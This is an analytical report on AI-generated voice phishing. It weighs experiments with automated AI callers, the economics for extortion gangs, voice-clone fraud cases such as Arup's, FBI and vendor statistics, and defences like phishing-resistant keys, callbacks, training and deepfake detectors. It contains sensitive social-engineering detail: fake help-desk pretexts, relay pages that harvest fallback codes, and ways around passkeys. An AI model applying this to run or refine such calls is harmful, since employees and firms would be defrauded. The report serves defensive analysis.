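People who notice that a caller's voice is artificial may still do what the caller asks. The best evidence for this is *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), in which Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues built an AI caller from commercial services and had it phone 240 volunteers. Each volunteer played a secretary at an invented company and had a sheet of company information, some of it confidential. Each took three calls, one of them fraudulent, without knowing that the callers were software.

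The AI caller obtained a secret from 124 of the 240 volunteers, or 52%. Warnings lowered its success rate from 77% among volunteers told only to act professionally to 33% among those told that they must protect the company's information and that criminals had already attacked the company by phone.

One of the three frauds closely resembles the call that the Financial Times described. The software posed as an IT support specialist and asked for the secretary's username and password. Figueiredo and colleagues published a breakdown of the failed calls, from which it is possible to work out how often this version succeeded:

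| Warning given to the volunteer | Passwords obtained by the fake IT specialist |
|---|---|
| None | 14 of 20 |
| Don't disclose confidential information | 8 of 20 |
| The same, with passwords given as an example | 7 of 20 |
| Criminals have attacked this company by phone | 6 of 20 |

The caller used a stock voice from ElevenLabs' library and did not imitate anyone. A fake help desk evidently doesn't need a cloned voice. The groups of 20 were small, but of all these experiments, this one comes closest to testing that directly.

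After the calls, the researchers revealed that the callers were software, and 82% of the volunteers said they had realised this at once or after a few exchanges. If so, at least 81 of the 240 both recognised the AI and gave it a secret:

124 who disclosed + 197 who noticed − 240 volunteers = 81

Some of the volunteers may have recognized the warning signs only in hindsight. An artificial voice is not in itself a sign of fraud, because honest companies also use automated callers. Volunteers who found the voice more realistic were more likely to disclose a secret, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2).

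The 52% is a poor guide to what would happen at a fund. The volunteers probably gave up secrets more easily than real employees would, because they were reading an invented password off a sheet and their role was to be helpful to callers. But they were also under less pressure, with no deadline and no worry about losing access to their email in the middle of the trading day. The caller knew little about them beyond their names, whereas UNC6671's callers often know who an employee's manager is. A password alone would also not be enough at a company that uses MFA. The volunteers never had to approve a login on a phone or type anything into a relay page, and none of these experiments tested whether an AI caller can guide someone through that.

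The software was also clumsy. In a quarter of the calls, it took more than two seconds on average to reply. It often interrupted people who were spelling something out, which would be a serious fault in a call meant to obtain a six-digit code. In some calls, it read out an unfilled placeholder instead of the chief executive's name. Newer voice software responds faster, and some of it can listen while it speaks, so an AI caller built in 2026 would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

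A contest in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, came closer to real working conditions than the laboratory studies because the people called were employees of real companies who hadn't volunteered. Two experienced human callers competed against an AI caller, according to IT Brew's *DEF CON's vishing competition shows off social engineering tricks* (2024). A member of the AI team wrote in KnowBe4's *Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing* that none of the targets "acted with any hesitancy". But the writer was a contestant from a company that sells security training, and a handful of calls on a stage are too few to establish a success rate.

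### Newer AI voices

Heiding and colleagues tested a later generation of voices, including products from Google, OpenAI and Sesame, a company that makes conversational AI voices. Each participant heard one recording or read one transcript from one of five scams and said whether they would comply. Overall, 16.5% said they would or were unsure. The figure was highest, at 36%, for a call that used a cloned voice to imitate a sister in distress.

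The 36% figure alone doesn't show how much the cloned voice contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison with the same plea from the same sister in a voice that didn't match hers. The story was also more emotional than the others, and a donation appeal in an ordinary human voice reached 33% without impersonating anyone the participant knew. With 4,100 participants, the researchers presumably did not copy the voice of anyone's own sister, so participants were imagining the relationship as well as the call.

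The calls most like those in August did badly. Two of the five scams were account-support calls, one in the name of MasterCard and one in the name of Gmail, and both had low compliance. The odds of complying were 5.33 times higher for the sister's call than for the MasterCard call, which implies that about 10% of participants would or might have complied with the latter:

0.36 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 0.56, and 0.56 ÷ 5.33 ≈ 0.11, which is the odds for a probability of about 10%

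A 10% chance of compliance per call can still be dangerous for a company. If attackers called ten employees who each had that chance of complying, the chance that at least one complied would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. It would be lower if an early target warned the others. The 10% also includes people who were only unsure. A fund's staff may be more careful than the general public, or may trust their own help desk more than they trust a stranger from MasterCard.

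Survey participants also heard a recording and said what they would do, rather than taking a live call. A live caller can answer objections and keep pressing, so the survey might understate compliance. But participants risk nothing by saying they might go along with a request, which might inflate the result. It is unclear which bias is larger.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a text-chat trial of romance-baiting, a fraud in which the criminal befriends someone online before asking for something. The trial had only 22 participants, who chatted with a human partner and with an AI partner that had the same instructions. About ten (46%) complied with the AI's request, and about four (18%) with the human's. The experiment suggests that software can win a stranger's trust in writing over repeated conversations, but it is weak evidence about a phone call in which a supposed colleague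 needs a code within minutes.

### How much money would an AI caller save?

Figueiredo and colleagues paid about $0.39 in phone and software charges for each fraudulent call. Divided by the success rate, that comes to $0.50 per secret from unwarned volunteers and $1.16 from the most strongly warned ones. These figures exclude the cost of building the system and finding people to call.

Heiding and colleagues estimated whether a criminal would make a profit. In their model, scammers who paid callers American wages would lose $27 an hour. Three of the six AI voices would earn $1 to $3 an hour, and the other three would lose money. They estimated that building the system would cost about $16,000, which the profitable voices would need 226 to 655 days of nonstop calling to recover. The researchers call the business roughly break-even, a less alarming conclusion than their abstract's, which describes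 AI-powered vishing as economically viable for several models. Profitability might improve quickly, though, because a small fall in running costs has a large effect on a margin of $1 an hour.

Hourly wages matter much less to a gang like UNC6671, whose victims have paid hundreds of thousands of dollars each. The rough calculation for its fake websites assumed 20 hours of calls a day for five weeks, or 500 hours, to reach 200 companies. A cost of $27 an hour would come to:

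500 × $27 = $13,500

That is less than 2% of a $750,000 ransom, and less than what Heiding and colleagues estimated the cost of building an AI caller to be. Callers paid per captured login may cost even less, so the gang would save very little by replacing them with AI.

Using AI callers might even lose a gang money. A botched call to a consumer wastes a few cents, but a botched call to a large fund can alert its security team and lose the gang a $750,000 payment. An AI caller that succeeds slightly less often than a practised human, or occasionally does something bizarre, would therefore be a poor choice for a gang with a short list of rich targets. That could change if AI callers became more persuasive than people. Heiding and colleagues found that the best AI voices roughly matched human callers and in some cases slightly surpassed them, but did not report superhuman persuasion.

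JPMorganChase's claim about scale is therefore more plausible for frauds against the public than for extortion against large financial firms.

### When would a cloned voice help?

Attackers posing as a help desk rarely need a cloned voice, and the trial with the fake IT specialist shows that a stock voice can be effective. But at a small fund with only a few technology staff, an analyst might know all of their voices. A stranger's voice could give the caller away there, so a clone would help if the attackers could find a recording to copy.

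It is less clear how much a clone would help in calls the other way, from a supposed employee to the help desk. The listening experiments give a rough idea of what it could add if the help desk worker knows the employee's voice. Listeners accepted a stranger with a similar voice as the same person in 11% to 26% of cases, and a clone in 59% to 83%, but they had heard the genuine voice seconds earlier. If the worker is at an outside contractor and has never heard the employee, the caller would only need to be of about the right age, sex and accent.

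Software that changes those broader features might therefore be more useful to a gang than an exact copy. It could let a man pose as a female analyst, or let the gang hire callers whose natural accent would sound out of place. Lavan and colleagues' British listeners were more likely to judge a voice human if it had a British accent, whether the voice was real or artificial. Neil Kirk, who led the research described in Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud*, warns that AI voices with convincing local accents make scams much harder to detect. Neither study tested calls between colleagues, but a gang that has to advertise for fluent English speakers would presumably benefit from a wider choice of callers.

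Cloning makes the most sense for impersonating a well-known executive, because recordings are easy to find. Employees who have never met the executive may still know the voice from company meetings, and a junior help desk worker might hesitate to refuse an impatient boss. McWalters, citing Google Threat Intelligence Group, writes that attackers already use clones built from public recordings in calls to help desks. This claim is more direct than the imagined case that opens the article, and it deserves some weight because Google investigates many intrusions. But Larsen and colleagues, who work for the same Google group, describe no such call by UNC6671.

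Posing as an executive is also riskier. A request to reset the chief executive's login is likely to attract more attention than one for a junior analyst's, and an assistant may know that the executive is in the next room. A gang that only wants files to hold for ransom may need no more than the analyst's account. Cloning an executive's voice makes more sense if the criminals want something that only a senior person can order, such as a large payment.

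AI could also help with these calls without producing a voice, for example by compiling a profile of each employee or suggesting answers to a human caller. Heiding and colleagues found that how persuasive a caller seemed predicted compliance better than how human the voice sounded. This evidence is limited because the same participants rated the caller and reported whether they would comply, and anyone inclined to comply would naturally rate the caller as persuasive. The finding does fit the 2024 trial, in which people gave passwords to a voice that most of them said they had recognised as artificial. For a gang posing as the help desk, knowing which login app a fund uses and who an analyst reports to would probably be more useful than a perfect voice clone.

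## Crime statistics, surveys and earlier voice-clone frauds

Criminals have used cloned voices in frauds, but the evidence that a voice was synthetic varies a good deal between cases. It is fairly strong for a fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm. In early 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer. According to Fortune (2024), he was suspicious at first. He then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and sent the criminals HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) in 15 transfers.

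Baron Chan, a senior Hong Kong police officer, said that everyone on the call except the victim was fake and that the criminals had imitated the voices using recordings from YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). Arup's spokesperson later told CNN that "fake voices and images were used" but gave no details because the investigation was continuing (Webjosh, *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim*). The police had described the fake voices in February, about three months before Arup came forward as the victim, so the claim did not start with the company, which might prefer to blame advanced technology rather than a careless employee. The criminals wanted a payment rather than the access that the August callers sought, and Arup said that nobody had compromised its internal systems.

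The evidence is weaker in an Italian case from February 2025. Callers posing as the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and his staff asked some of Italy's richest people for about €1 million each, supposedly to free journalists kidnapped in the Middle East. Euronews (2025) lists Giorgio Armani and Patrizio Bertelli of Prada among the targets. The only known victim to pay was Massimo Moratti, an oil businessman and former owner of the football club Inter Milan. LaPresse (2025) reports that Milan prosecutors traced nearly €1 million of his money to a Dutch bank account and froze it.

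ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025) reported that the callers had "allegedly" used an AI-generated voice. Crosetto referred to "my falsified voice" in a post quoted in The News International's *Italian businessman loses €1m to scammers using AI-generated voice*. He knew that he had not made the calls, but he could not tell from that alone whether the voice came from software or a good mimic. Much of the fraud did not need his voice. Crosetto discovered it when a friend asked why his secretary had phoned for the friend's mobile number, and LaPresse mentions a fake general. Prosecutors were investigating two Dutch suspects, according to ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025), and any recordings the prosecutors obtained might show whether the voice was cloned.

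Criminals also impersonated senior American officials in 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists warnings issued on 15 May and 19 December about this "malicious messaging campaign". The May warning mentioned AI-generated voice messages as well as texts. Recipients can save voice messages for investigators, so these cases could produce better evidence than unrecorded live calls.

In all three cases, the criminals imitated prominent people, which fits the earlier conclusion about when cloning is worth the trouble. But such cases are the easiest to discover, because a minister or a chief financial officer can say publicly that the call was fake. If a gang cloned a junior analyst's voice to fool a help desk, the analyst might never find out. The known cases show that criminals can profit from voice cloning, but they are a poor guide to how often criminals use it.

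### What the FBI counts

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. For the first time, it recorded which complaints were related to AI. There were 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million.

A complaint counts as "AI related" if it refers to artificial intelligence. The label would therefore cover a complaint from someone who heard a cloned voice, but also one from someone who lost money in a bogus AI trading scheme or thought a chatbot had written a fraudulent email.

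| Type of crime | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI | Share | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million |
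| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million |
| Data breach | 3,963 | 60 | 1.5% | $4.3 million |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3 million |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI describes criminals who use AI to hold thousands of slightly different written conversations, or to make videos in which a celebrity seems to recommend an investment. Some of those videos contain cloned voices, but the videos have little in common with a phone call to a hedge fund.

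The figure closest to a count of voice clones is for "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to these in 2025, about 0.6% of the AI-related losses. The FBI describes them as scams that use voice cloning, but in the older version a stranger simply cries on the phone to a frightened grandparent. A victim who later reads about cloning may conclude that software made the voice, and the FBI does not describe any check on this.

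The AI total could be too low, because many victims don't know that criminals used AI on them, as the FBI points out. It could also be too high, because some victims blame AI wrongly. There is a further puzzle in the table of AI complaints. The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, but the types add up to 13,496 complaints:

22,364 − 13,496 = 8,868

About 40% of the AI-related complaints therefore have no published crime type. Many ordinary complaints lack one too, so this probably just reflects how analysts sort them, but it makes the breakdown less reliable.

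The report can't show whether AI fraud is rising, because the FBI has no comparable figure for 2024. The report also doesn't count voice phishing separately from phishing by email or text. A company that lost files to UNC6671 might appear under phishing, data breach or extortion, depending on how an analyst classified the complaint.

Other writers have drawn stronger conclusions from these figures than the FBI did. SecureWorld's *FBI* discusses the losses from business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals trick a company into sending money, under a heading in which voice cloning "enters the kill chain". The FBI wrote only that criminals *can* use voice cloning to request a payment. The 135 business email compromise complaints that mentioned AI accounted for 1% of the category's $3.05 billion in losses. Another fraud as large as Arup's would nearly double those AI-related losses, so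 a single phone or video call could make them jump from one year to the next.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, put AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group started from the FBI's data and estimated total losses of $148.2 billion, including crimes that nobody reported. Its AI figure seems to come from applying the same multiplier:

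$148.2 billion ÷ $20.9 billion ≈ 7.1, and 7.1 × $893 million ≈ $6.3 billion

If so, the larger number adds no information about AI. It also rests on the assumption that victims of AI fraud are as likely to report it as other victims, which nobody has shown.

### Britain's warning about AI-assisted attacks

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This is better evidence than a security company's marketing, because the NCSC is a government agency that hears directly from victims. But the statement doesn't include a count, and it concerns a different kind of attack.

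The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) is about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that developers built for authorised security testing and that criminals now use to direct AI agents against other people's systems. The agents don't have to persuade anyone to do anything, because they look for weaknesses in services that are open to the internet. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that they exploit these weaknesses "in quick succession".

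The agency added that the weaknesses were old and that the agents' tools gave criminals no new abilities. The speed, scale and cost of the attacks had changed, partly because cheap and capable AI models are now easy to get. Three weeks earlier, Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, had similarly said that AI had not created new ways to attack and that the danger came from long-tolerated vulnerabilities that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

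The NCSC's warning is good evidence that AI has made one kind of attack cheaper to run in large numbers, but it is much weaker evidence about phone calls. An agent that attacks a server can try thousands of times and see at once whether each attempt worked, while a caller gets a few minutes with an employee who may warn her colleagues. The cheap models behind these agents could also run an AI caller, but the warning isn't evidence that criminals are using them that way. The rise it described also began in September, after the calls to the hedge funds.

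### The 442 percent rise

Articles about voice phishing often mention that it rose by 442%. The number comes from CrowdStrike's 2025 Global Threat Report, which compares the second half of 2024 with the first. The data therefore stop about 19 months before the hedge funds received their calls.­

CrowdStrike's accounts of the rise differ on the cause. In its press release, CrowdStrike (2025) credited "AI-driven phishing and impersonation tactics". In a blog post about the same report, CrowdStrike (2025) said criminals had turned to help desk calls and to callback phishing, in which an email persuades the victim to phone the criminals. It did not cite AI as a cause there. Adam Meyers, who runs the company's work on adversaries, said in IT Brew's *CrowdStrike sees ‘massive increase’ in voice phishing* (2025) that much of the rise came from attackers who had noticed technical defences improving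 and targeted people instead.

The details favour the explanations that don't involve AI. In most of the 2024 campaigns, callers posed as IT support staff, according to Optery's *CrowdStrike’s 2025 Global Threat Report Reveals Phone-Based Social Engineering Is Surging* (2025). A stranger can do that in their own voice. The press release names three groups as examples, including Chatty Spider (Google's UNC3753), whose callers also pose as IT support.

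It is also unclear what the reported increase measures. The blog post refers to vishing "attacks", the executive summary of CrowdStrike (2025) to "operations", and ASIS International's *Vishing is Calling. Don't Answer* to "intrusions". An attack might be one phone call, while an operation might involve hundreds. If the company counted only intrusions, it left out every call that failed.

The press release gives no starting number. A rise of 442% means that the second figure was 5.42 times the first, and small numbers can produce that:

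65 ÷ 12 ≈ 5.42

CrowdStrike's percentage would be the same whether cases rose from 12 to 65 or from 12,000 to 65,000. If the numbers were small, a single busy gang could account for most of the rise. CrowdStrike mainly sees attacks on its own customers and the cases it investigates, so part of the rise could come from changes in whom it monitored or how closely. Voice phishing probably did increase in late 2024, but the percentage is a poor measure of how much, and it doesn't measure voice cloning.

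### Mutare's survey

Mutare, a company in Chicago, published its 2026 Voice Threat Survey on 4 August, a day before Bloomberg's story. Randall combined the survey and the story on 6 August and reported that vishing had "reached a tipping point". The phrase comes from the title of Mutare's press release, *2026 Voice Threat Survey Reveals Voice Security Has Reached a Tipping Point* (2026). Mutare's main product is a "Voice Firewall" that blocks unwanted calls before they reach employees. Mutare calls the survey independent in the release but proprietary on its web page, *2026 Voice Threat Survey* (2026), and "proprietary" seems more accurate.

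PLANADVISER's *Businesses Want Cybersecurity to Protect Voice Recordings, per Survey* reports that 53.6% of respondents said robocalls were affecting their business, 51.2% said spam calls were and 38.9% said voice phishing was. On AI voice attacks and deepfakes, 45% were somewhat concerned and 22.3% extremely concerned. None of these answers shows how many companies had received a call in a cloned voice, and a respondent could be extremely concerned about deepfakes because of a news article.

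Only 7.1% of the respondents worked in financial services, compared with 29.4% each in healthcare and technology. Neither the press release nor PLANADVISER says how many people responded. Mutare polled more than 300 people for its 2023 survey, according to JSA's *Mutare Releases Voice Threat Survey*. If the 2026 survey was about the same size, roughly 21 respondents worked in finance, and perhaps none of them worked at a hedge fund.

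The 2023 respondents were attending trade events for security, networking and customer service. People at such events have probably thought more about suspicious calls than most office workers, and some sell protection against them. Mutare doesn't explain in its 2026 release how it found that year's respondents.

The survey's earlier results are the best argument against a tipping point. In 2026, 93% of respondents agreed that voice security belonged in a company's cybersecurity and risk management programme, but 94% had agreed with almost the same statement in 2024 (Mutare, 2024). It is also hard to see why anyone would disagree with it.

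### What a usable count would need

Voice phishing can become more common without any change in voice cloning. Gangs might hire more callers, or, as Meyers suggested, better login security might push them from email to the phone. CrowdStrike's 442% figure would be the same even if every caller in 2024 had used their own voice. Cloning can also spread without raising the figures for voice phishing. The Arup fraud took place on a video call, and the FBI would probably count the same fraud against an American company as business email compromise.

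A useful statistic would have to separate voice clones from generic AI voices and voice changers. It would have to cover a fixed group of companies, so that adding customers couldn't cause a rise, and include failed calls as well as successful ones. Above all, someone would have to examine recordings, because the person who took the call often can't tell whether the voice was cloned.

Software can help with that, but its mistakes matter a great deal when clones are rare. Suppose that a group of companies recorded 10,000 fraudulent calls, of which 100 used a clone. A detector that caught 90% of the clones and wrongly flagged 2% of the other calls would flag:

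90 + (0.02 × 9,900) = 288 calls

That is almost three times the real number. Researchers who knew the detector's error rates could correct for them:

(288 − 0.02 × 10,000) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 100

But the correction works only if the assumed error rates are right for real phone calls and current cloning tools. If the detector wrongly flagged 3% of human callers and the researchers assumed 2%, they would estimate about 210 clones instead of 100.

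The existing collections of cases can't fill this gap. *V.O.I.C.E* (Sharma and Dudas, 2026) uses 569 incidents from an AI incident database, the US Federal Trade Commission and the IC3, along with 2,221 Reddit discussions, to classify the harms that synthetic voices can cause. Such a broad collection suits that purpose but would be much less suitable for measuring a trend, since more press coverage produces more entries. Such databases can also repeat press errors, as the OECD's entry on the hedge fund calls shows.

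Companies' own security tests also provide little evidence. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches included only 35 simulated voice phishing campaigns, compared with thousands by email, according to Alvarez and colleagues. Those tests could at least show how often employees give in to a human caller, a baseline for judging whether a cloned voice succeeds more often.

A company could start by keeping recordings of suspicious calls to its help desk. The recordings would capture callers who pose as employees but miss UNC6671's calls to employees' own mobile phones.

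## Which defences stop such calls

UNC6671 often calls employees on their personal phones, so any defence that needs the call's audio will miss many of its attempts. The defences with the strongest case protect the login instead, so their effectiveness doesn't depend on who is speaking or whether the voice is real.

### Keys that work only on the genuine site

Phishing-resistant MFA relies on a pair of linked numbers. When an analyst registers a hardware key or passkey with her fund's login service, the device creates a pair for that service's web address, keeps one number secret and gives the service the other. At each login, the service sends a fresh random number. The device uses its secret number to sign the random number together with the web address open in the browser, and the service checks the signature with the number it received at registration.

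Suppose a caller talks her into opening a relay page. The attackers can fetch a random number from the real service and pass it to her browser. But her device holds no secret number for the fake address open in the browser, so it signs nothing. Even if it did, the signature would cover the wrong address and the real service would reject it. This protects her even if she doesn't notice that the address is wrong.

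The best-known evidence comes from Google. In a July 2018 item carried by Security Boulevard, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that none of Google's more than 85,000 employees had been successfully phished on their work accounts since early 2017, when the company made hardware keys compulsory. The claim presumably comes from Google itself, and there was no comparison group without keys. On the current campaign, Goodwin writes that text-message codes and push approvals offer little protection, and that Google, the FBI and CISA all recommend phishing-resistant MFA.

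The most common gap is probably a fallback login method. If the login service still accepts a code from someone who has left her key at home, a relay page can display a false message that the key has failed and ask for the code. Google's January advice, which The Hacker News (2026) summarised, therefore includes removing text messages and phone calls as login methods.

Keys also protect only the login. In the 2025 attacks on Salesforce customers, callers persuaded employees to connect a malicious app to their company's real account. A key doesn't prevent this, because the employee is on the genuine site. Reams and colleagues warn of a variant in which callers pose as outside vendors and get the help desk to approve such an app.

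Attackers can also bypass some passkeys with malicious software on the employee's computer. Unit 42 showed that such software can abuse the set-up and recovery steps for Google's synced passkeys, which a user can share between devices, and extract their secret numbers. A hardware key is harder to copy, but a gang that takes control of the employee's screen, as UNC3753 does, could still use a session she has already opened.

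The Hacker News' *Attackers Use Passkey Phishing to Hijack Microsoft Cloud Accounts and Exfiltrate Data* (2026) reports on attacks described by Microsoft that took over cloud accounts. "Passkey phishing" here seems to mean that the attackers used passkeys as a cover story, as UNC6671 does, so the report isn't evidence that they defeated a passkey.

Once a fund removes its fallback codes, the easiest way in may be the help desk, which still has to replace lost keys.

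### Calling back and checking identity

An employee can defeat caller ID spoofing by hanging up and dialling the help desk number she already has, because spoofing can't redirect a return call. Heaton (2026), in *The call that comes from your own IT desk*, recommends such a callback rule to companies. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) gives the public similar advice and adds that nobody has to stay on the line.

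The rule works as well against a perfect voice clone as against a stranger's voice. Phil Wylie, a security consultant quoted by SiliconANGLE, similarly says of the August calls that effective checks don't rely on an employee recognising a voice.

The weakness of a callback rule is that the employee has to follow it while the caller is pressing her not to. The caller might say the help desk has a two-hour queue, or offer a "direct line" that leads back to the gang. A fund can make the decision easier by promising that its real help desk will never ring staff and ask them to log in. There seems to be no published trial of how often employees under pressure follow a callback rule, so the case for it is based on reasoning about how it works.

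Help desks can likewise call the employee on the number in her file before they reset anything. This fails if the gang has moved her number to its own SIM card, or if the caller claims to have lost the phone, which is a common and often honest reason for needing a reset.

The help desk then needs another way to identify her. Reams and colleagues recommend a live video call in which the employee holds a government ID next to her face, as a temporary measure when the risk is high. A help desk worker at an outside contractor would also need a photograph on file to compare with her face, since an impostor's forged ID will show the impostor's face. The Arup fraud, in which criminals faked a whole video meeting, is a reason not to treat video as proof. Coming to the office is safer, but an analyst who is travelling can't do it.

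The cost in labour is small. Suppose that a firm has 3,000 employees, each of whom needs one reset a year, and that a proper check adds ten minutes:

3,000 × 10 minutes = 500 hours a year

That is a little over a quarter of one full-time job. A bigger problem is that a trader will sometimes be locked out of a moving market during those ten minutes. Wes (2026) writes in *The help desk is becoming the new intrusion broker* that slowing every request harms a firm's business, but rewarding only quickly closed tickets may give a convincing caller lasting access. Wes suggests demanding independent evidence only for consequential changes, which would include replacing someone's second proof but not answering a question about a printer.

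Goodwin proposes checks as strict as those for wire transfers. Hedge funds should find this fairly natural, because many already call back on a known number before sending a large payment.

### Training

Researchers have tested security training on tens of thousands of employees, though almost always with email. In one of the strongest trials, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital group over eight months. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in a control group, only an error message. The trained groups fell for the emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. In the control group, 1.6% fell for a message about an Outlook password and 31% for one about vacation policy. How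 recently an employee had taken the annual security course made no significant difference.

In *Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) randomly assigned 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm to lectures, lectures with exercises, or no training. Neither kind of training significantly changed how many people clicked on the phishing email or how many reported it.

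Two studies linked training pages to more clicks on phishing emails. In a trial reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), half the participants were shown a voluntary training page after a mistake. In that group, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group that wasn't shown the page. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 campaigns at a university and estimated that clicking and then seeing a training page raised an employee's chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suspect that people grow bolder when a mistake has no consequences. However, everyone who clicked was sent to the page, so the study can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click. The increase largely disappeared when the page used emotional framing or urged employees to report suspicious messages.

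*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) has the most favourable result. It reports that repeated simulations with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. This fall over time is weaker evidence than a comparison with untrained colleagues would be, because the later emails may have been easier to spot. Holidays also reduced clicking for part of that year.

The effects are small partly because few people read the material. In the hospital trial, more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) examined which parts of such training work. According to Ho and colleagues' summary of its results, emails warning of consequences helped as much as the training.

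Small improvements are also worth less against a gang that needs only one success. In relative terms, training made the hospital's staff 9.5% less likely to fail. If it did the same for phone calls, an employee's 10% chance of giving in would fall to 9.05%. A gang that tried ten such employees would see its chance of at least one success fall only from 65% to:

1 − 0.9095¹⁰ ≈ 61%

It is uncertain whether the email results carry over to phone calls. Verizon's 2026 breach report gives a median "click rate" of 2% for phone-based simulations and 1.4% for email, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. The phone figure measures how often people fail tests by text message and voice call combined, and it does not compare trained and untrained staff.

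The AI caller trial by Figueiredo and colleagues is more encouraging, since strong warnings more than halved the number of volunteers who gave up a secret. But those volunteers had to watch a video in full and were called soon afterwards. A fund might get some of that benefit by warning its staff on the day it learns of a campaign. Goodwin also recommends giving employees a script for unexpected calls and a clear way to report them. A report from the first employee called could protect colleagues called later, even if training did not help the first.

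### Software that detects synthetic speech

Detectors look for traces that speech software leaves in a recording, and the best ones are now extremely accurate on clean audio. In *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) report the October results of a Podonos test of 28 systems on 4,524 short clips, half of them artificial. Their company's two models each made three mistakes, and 13 of the systems scored at least 95%.

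They work for the winner, but Podonos scored the entries against answers it keeps private. A larger problem is that the genuine clips came from three well-known public speech collections. A detector might have learned to recognise those collections, which wouldn't help it with a stranger on the phone. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* also warns that the test covers only English and will soon be out of date. Podonos has prepared phone-quality versions of the clips but had published no results for them by the end of October.

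The products also vary widely. The head of Reality Defender wrote that the hedge fund calls proved a voice is no longer proof. The company's product gave no verdict on 17% of the clips, and it labelled as fake 54% of the genuine voices for which it did give one.

Detectors have done much worse outside the laboratory. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) describes an earlier test on real-world deepfakes collected in 2024, in which a standard accuracy score for audio detectors fell by about half. *Explainable-by-Design Audio Deepfake Detection via Wiener-Hopf Linear Prediction* (2026) found that phone filtering and noise badly degraded a detector trained on clean audio, which did no better than guessing in heavy noise. Retraining it on similarly degraded recordings recovered most of the loss.

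The most relevant test comes from Microsoft. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) had 80 people make phone calls to call centre agents, some as themselves and some as fraudsters using cloned voices. When set to flag 1% of genuine callers, the researchers' preferred detector caught 88.2% of the clones fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. Newer detectors may do better.

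A 1% false alarm rate sounds low, but almost all calls to a help desk are genuine. Suppose that a fund's help desk takes 10,000 calls a year, and that its detector flags 1% of human voices and catches 88.2% of clones. The number of false alarms for each true one then depends on how many of the calls use a clone:

| Clones among 10,000 calls | True alarms | False alarms | False alarms per true alarm |
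|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88.2 | 99.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 99.9 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 100.0 | 113 |

Nobody knows which row is realistic, but ten cloned calls a year to one fund's help desk would already be a lot. A hundred false alarms a year is about two a week, which a help desk could handle by calling each person back. But after fifty false alarms in a row, staff might let the next flagged call through without checking. If a detector matched Neural Defend's studio results on the phone, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the middle row would have only about one false alarm for each true one.

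Even a perfect detector would not stop a human caller. It might help one, because a help desk worker who sees "genuine voice" on the screen could take that to mean "genuine employee". The people who made most of UNC6671's calls would probably have passed such a test.

### Limiting what a stolen login can do

According to SiliconANGLE, Google's August advice also includes measures for after an employee gives in: blocking logins from personal devices the employer doesn't manage, shortening sessions, making staff log in again every day, and treating bulk file access by scripts as seriously as bulk downloads.

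The rule about devices may be the most useful, because it can also prevent a break-in. During a relay attack, the real service receives the login from the attackers' machine. If it admits only computers that the fund manages, it will turn the attackers away even though they have the analyst's password and code. The same kind of rule can stop attackers from using a stolen session token because the service also checks the device, as MOREnet's *"No Cookies for You!" (At Least from Google Workspace)* explains. Rules based only on location are weaker, since attackers can use a commercial VPN to appear in the right country. A device rule is inconvenient for employees who read work email on their own phones, and a gang can try to exploit any exception made for them. It also doesn't stop callers who take control of the employee's computer.

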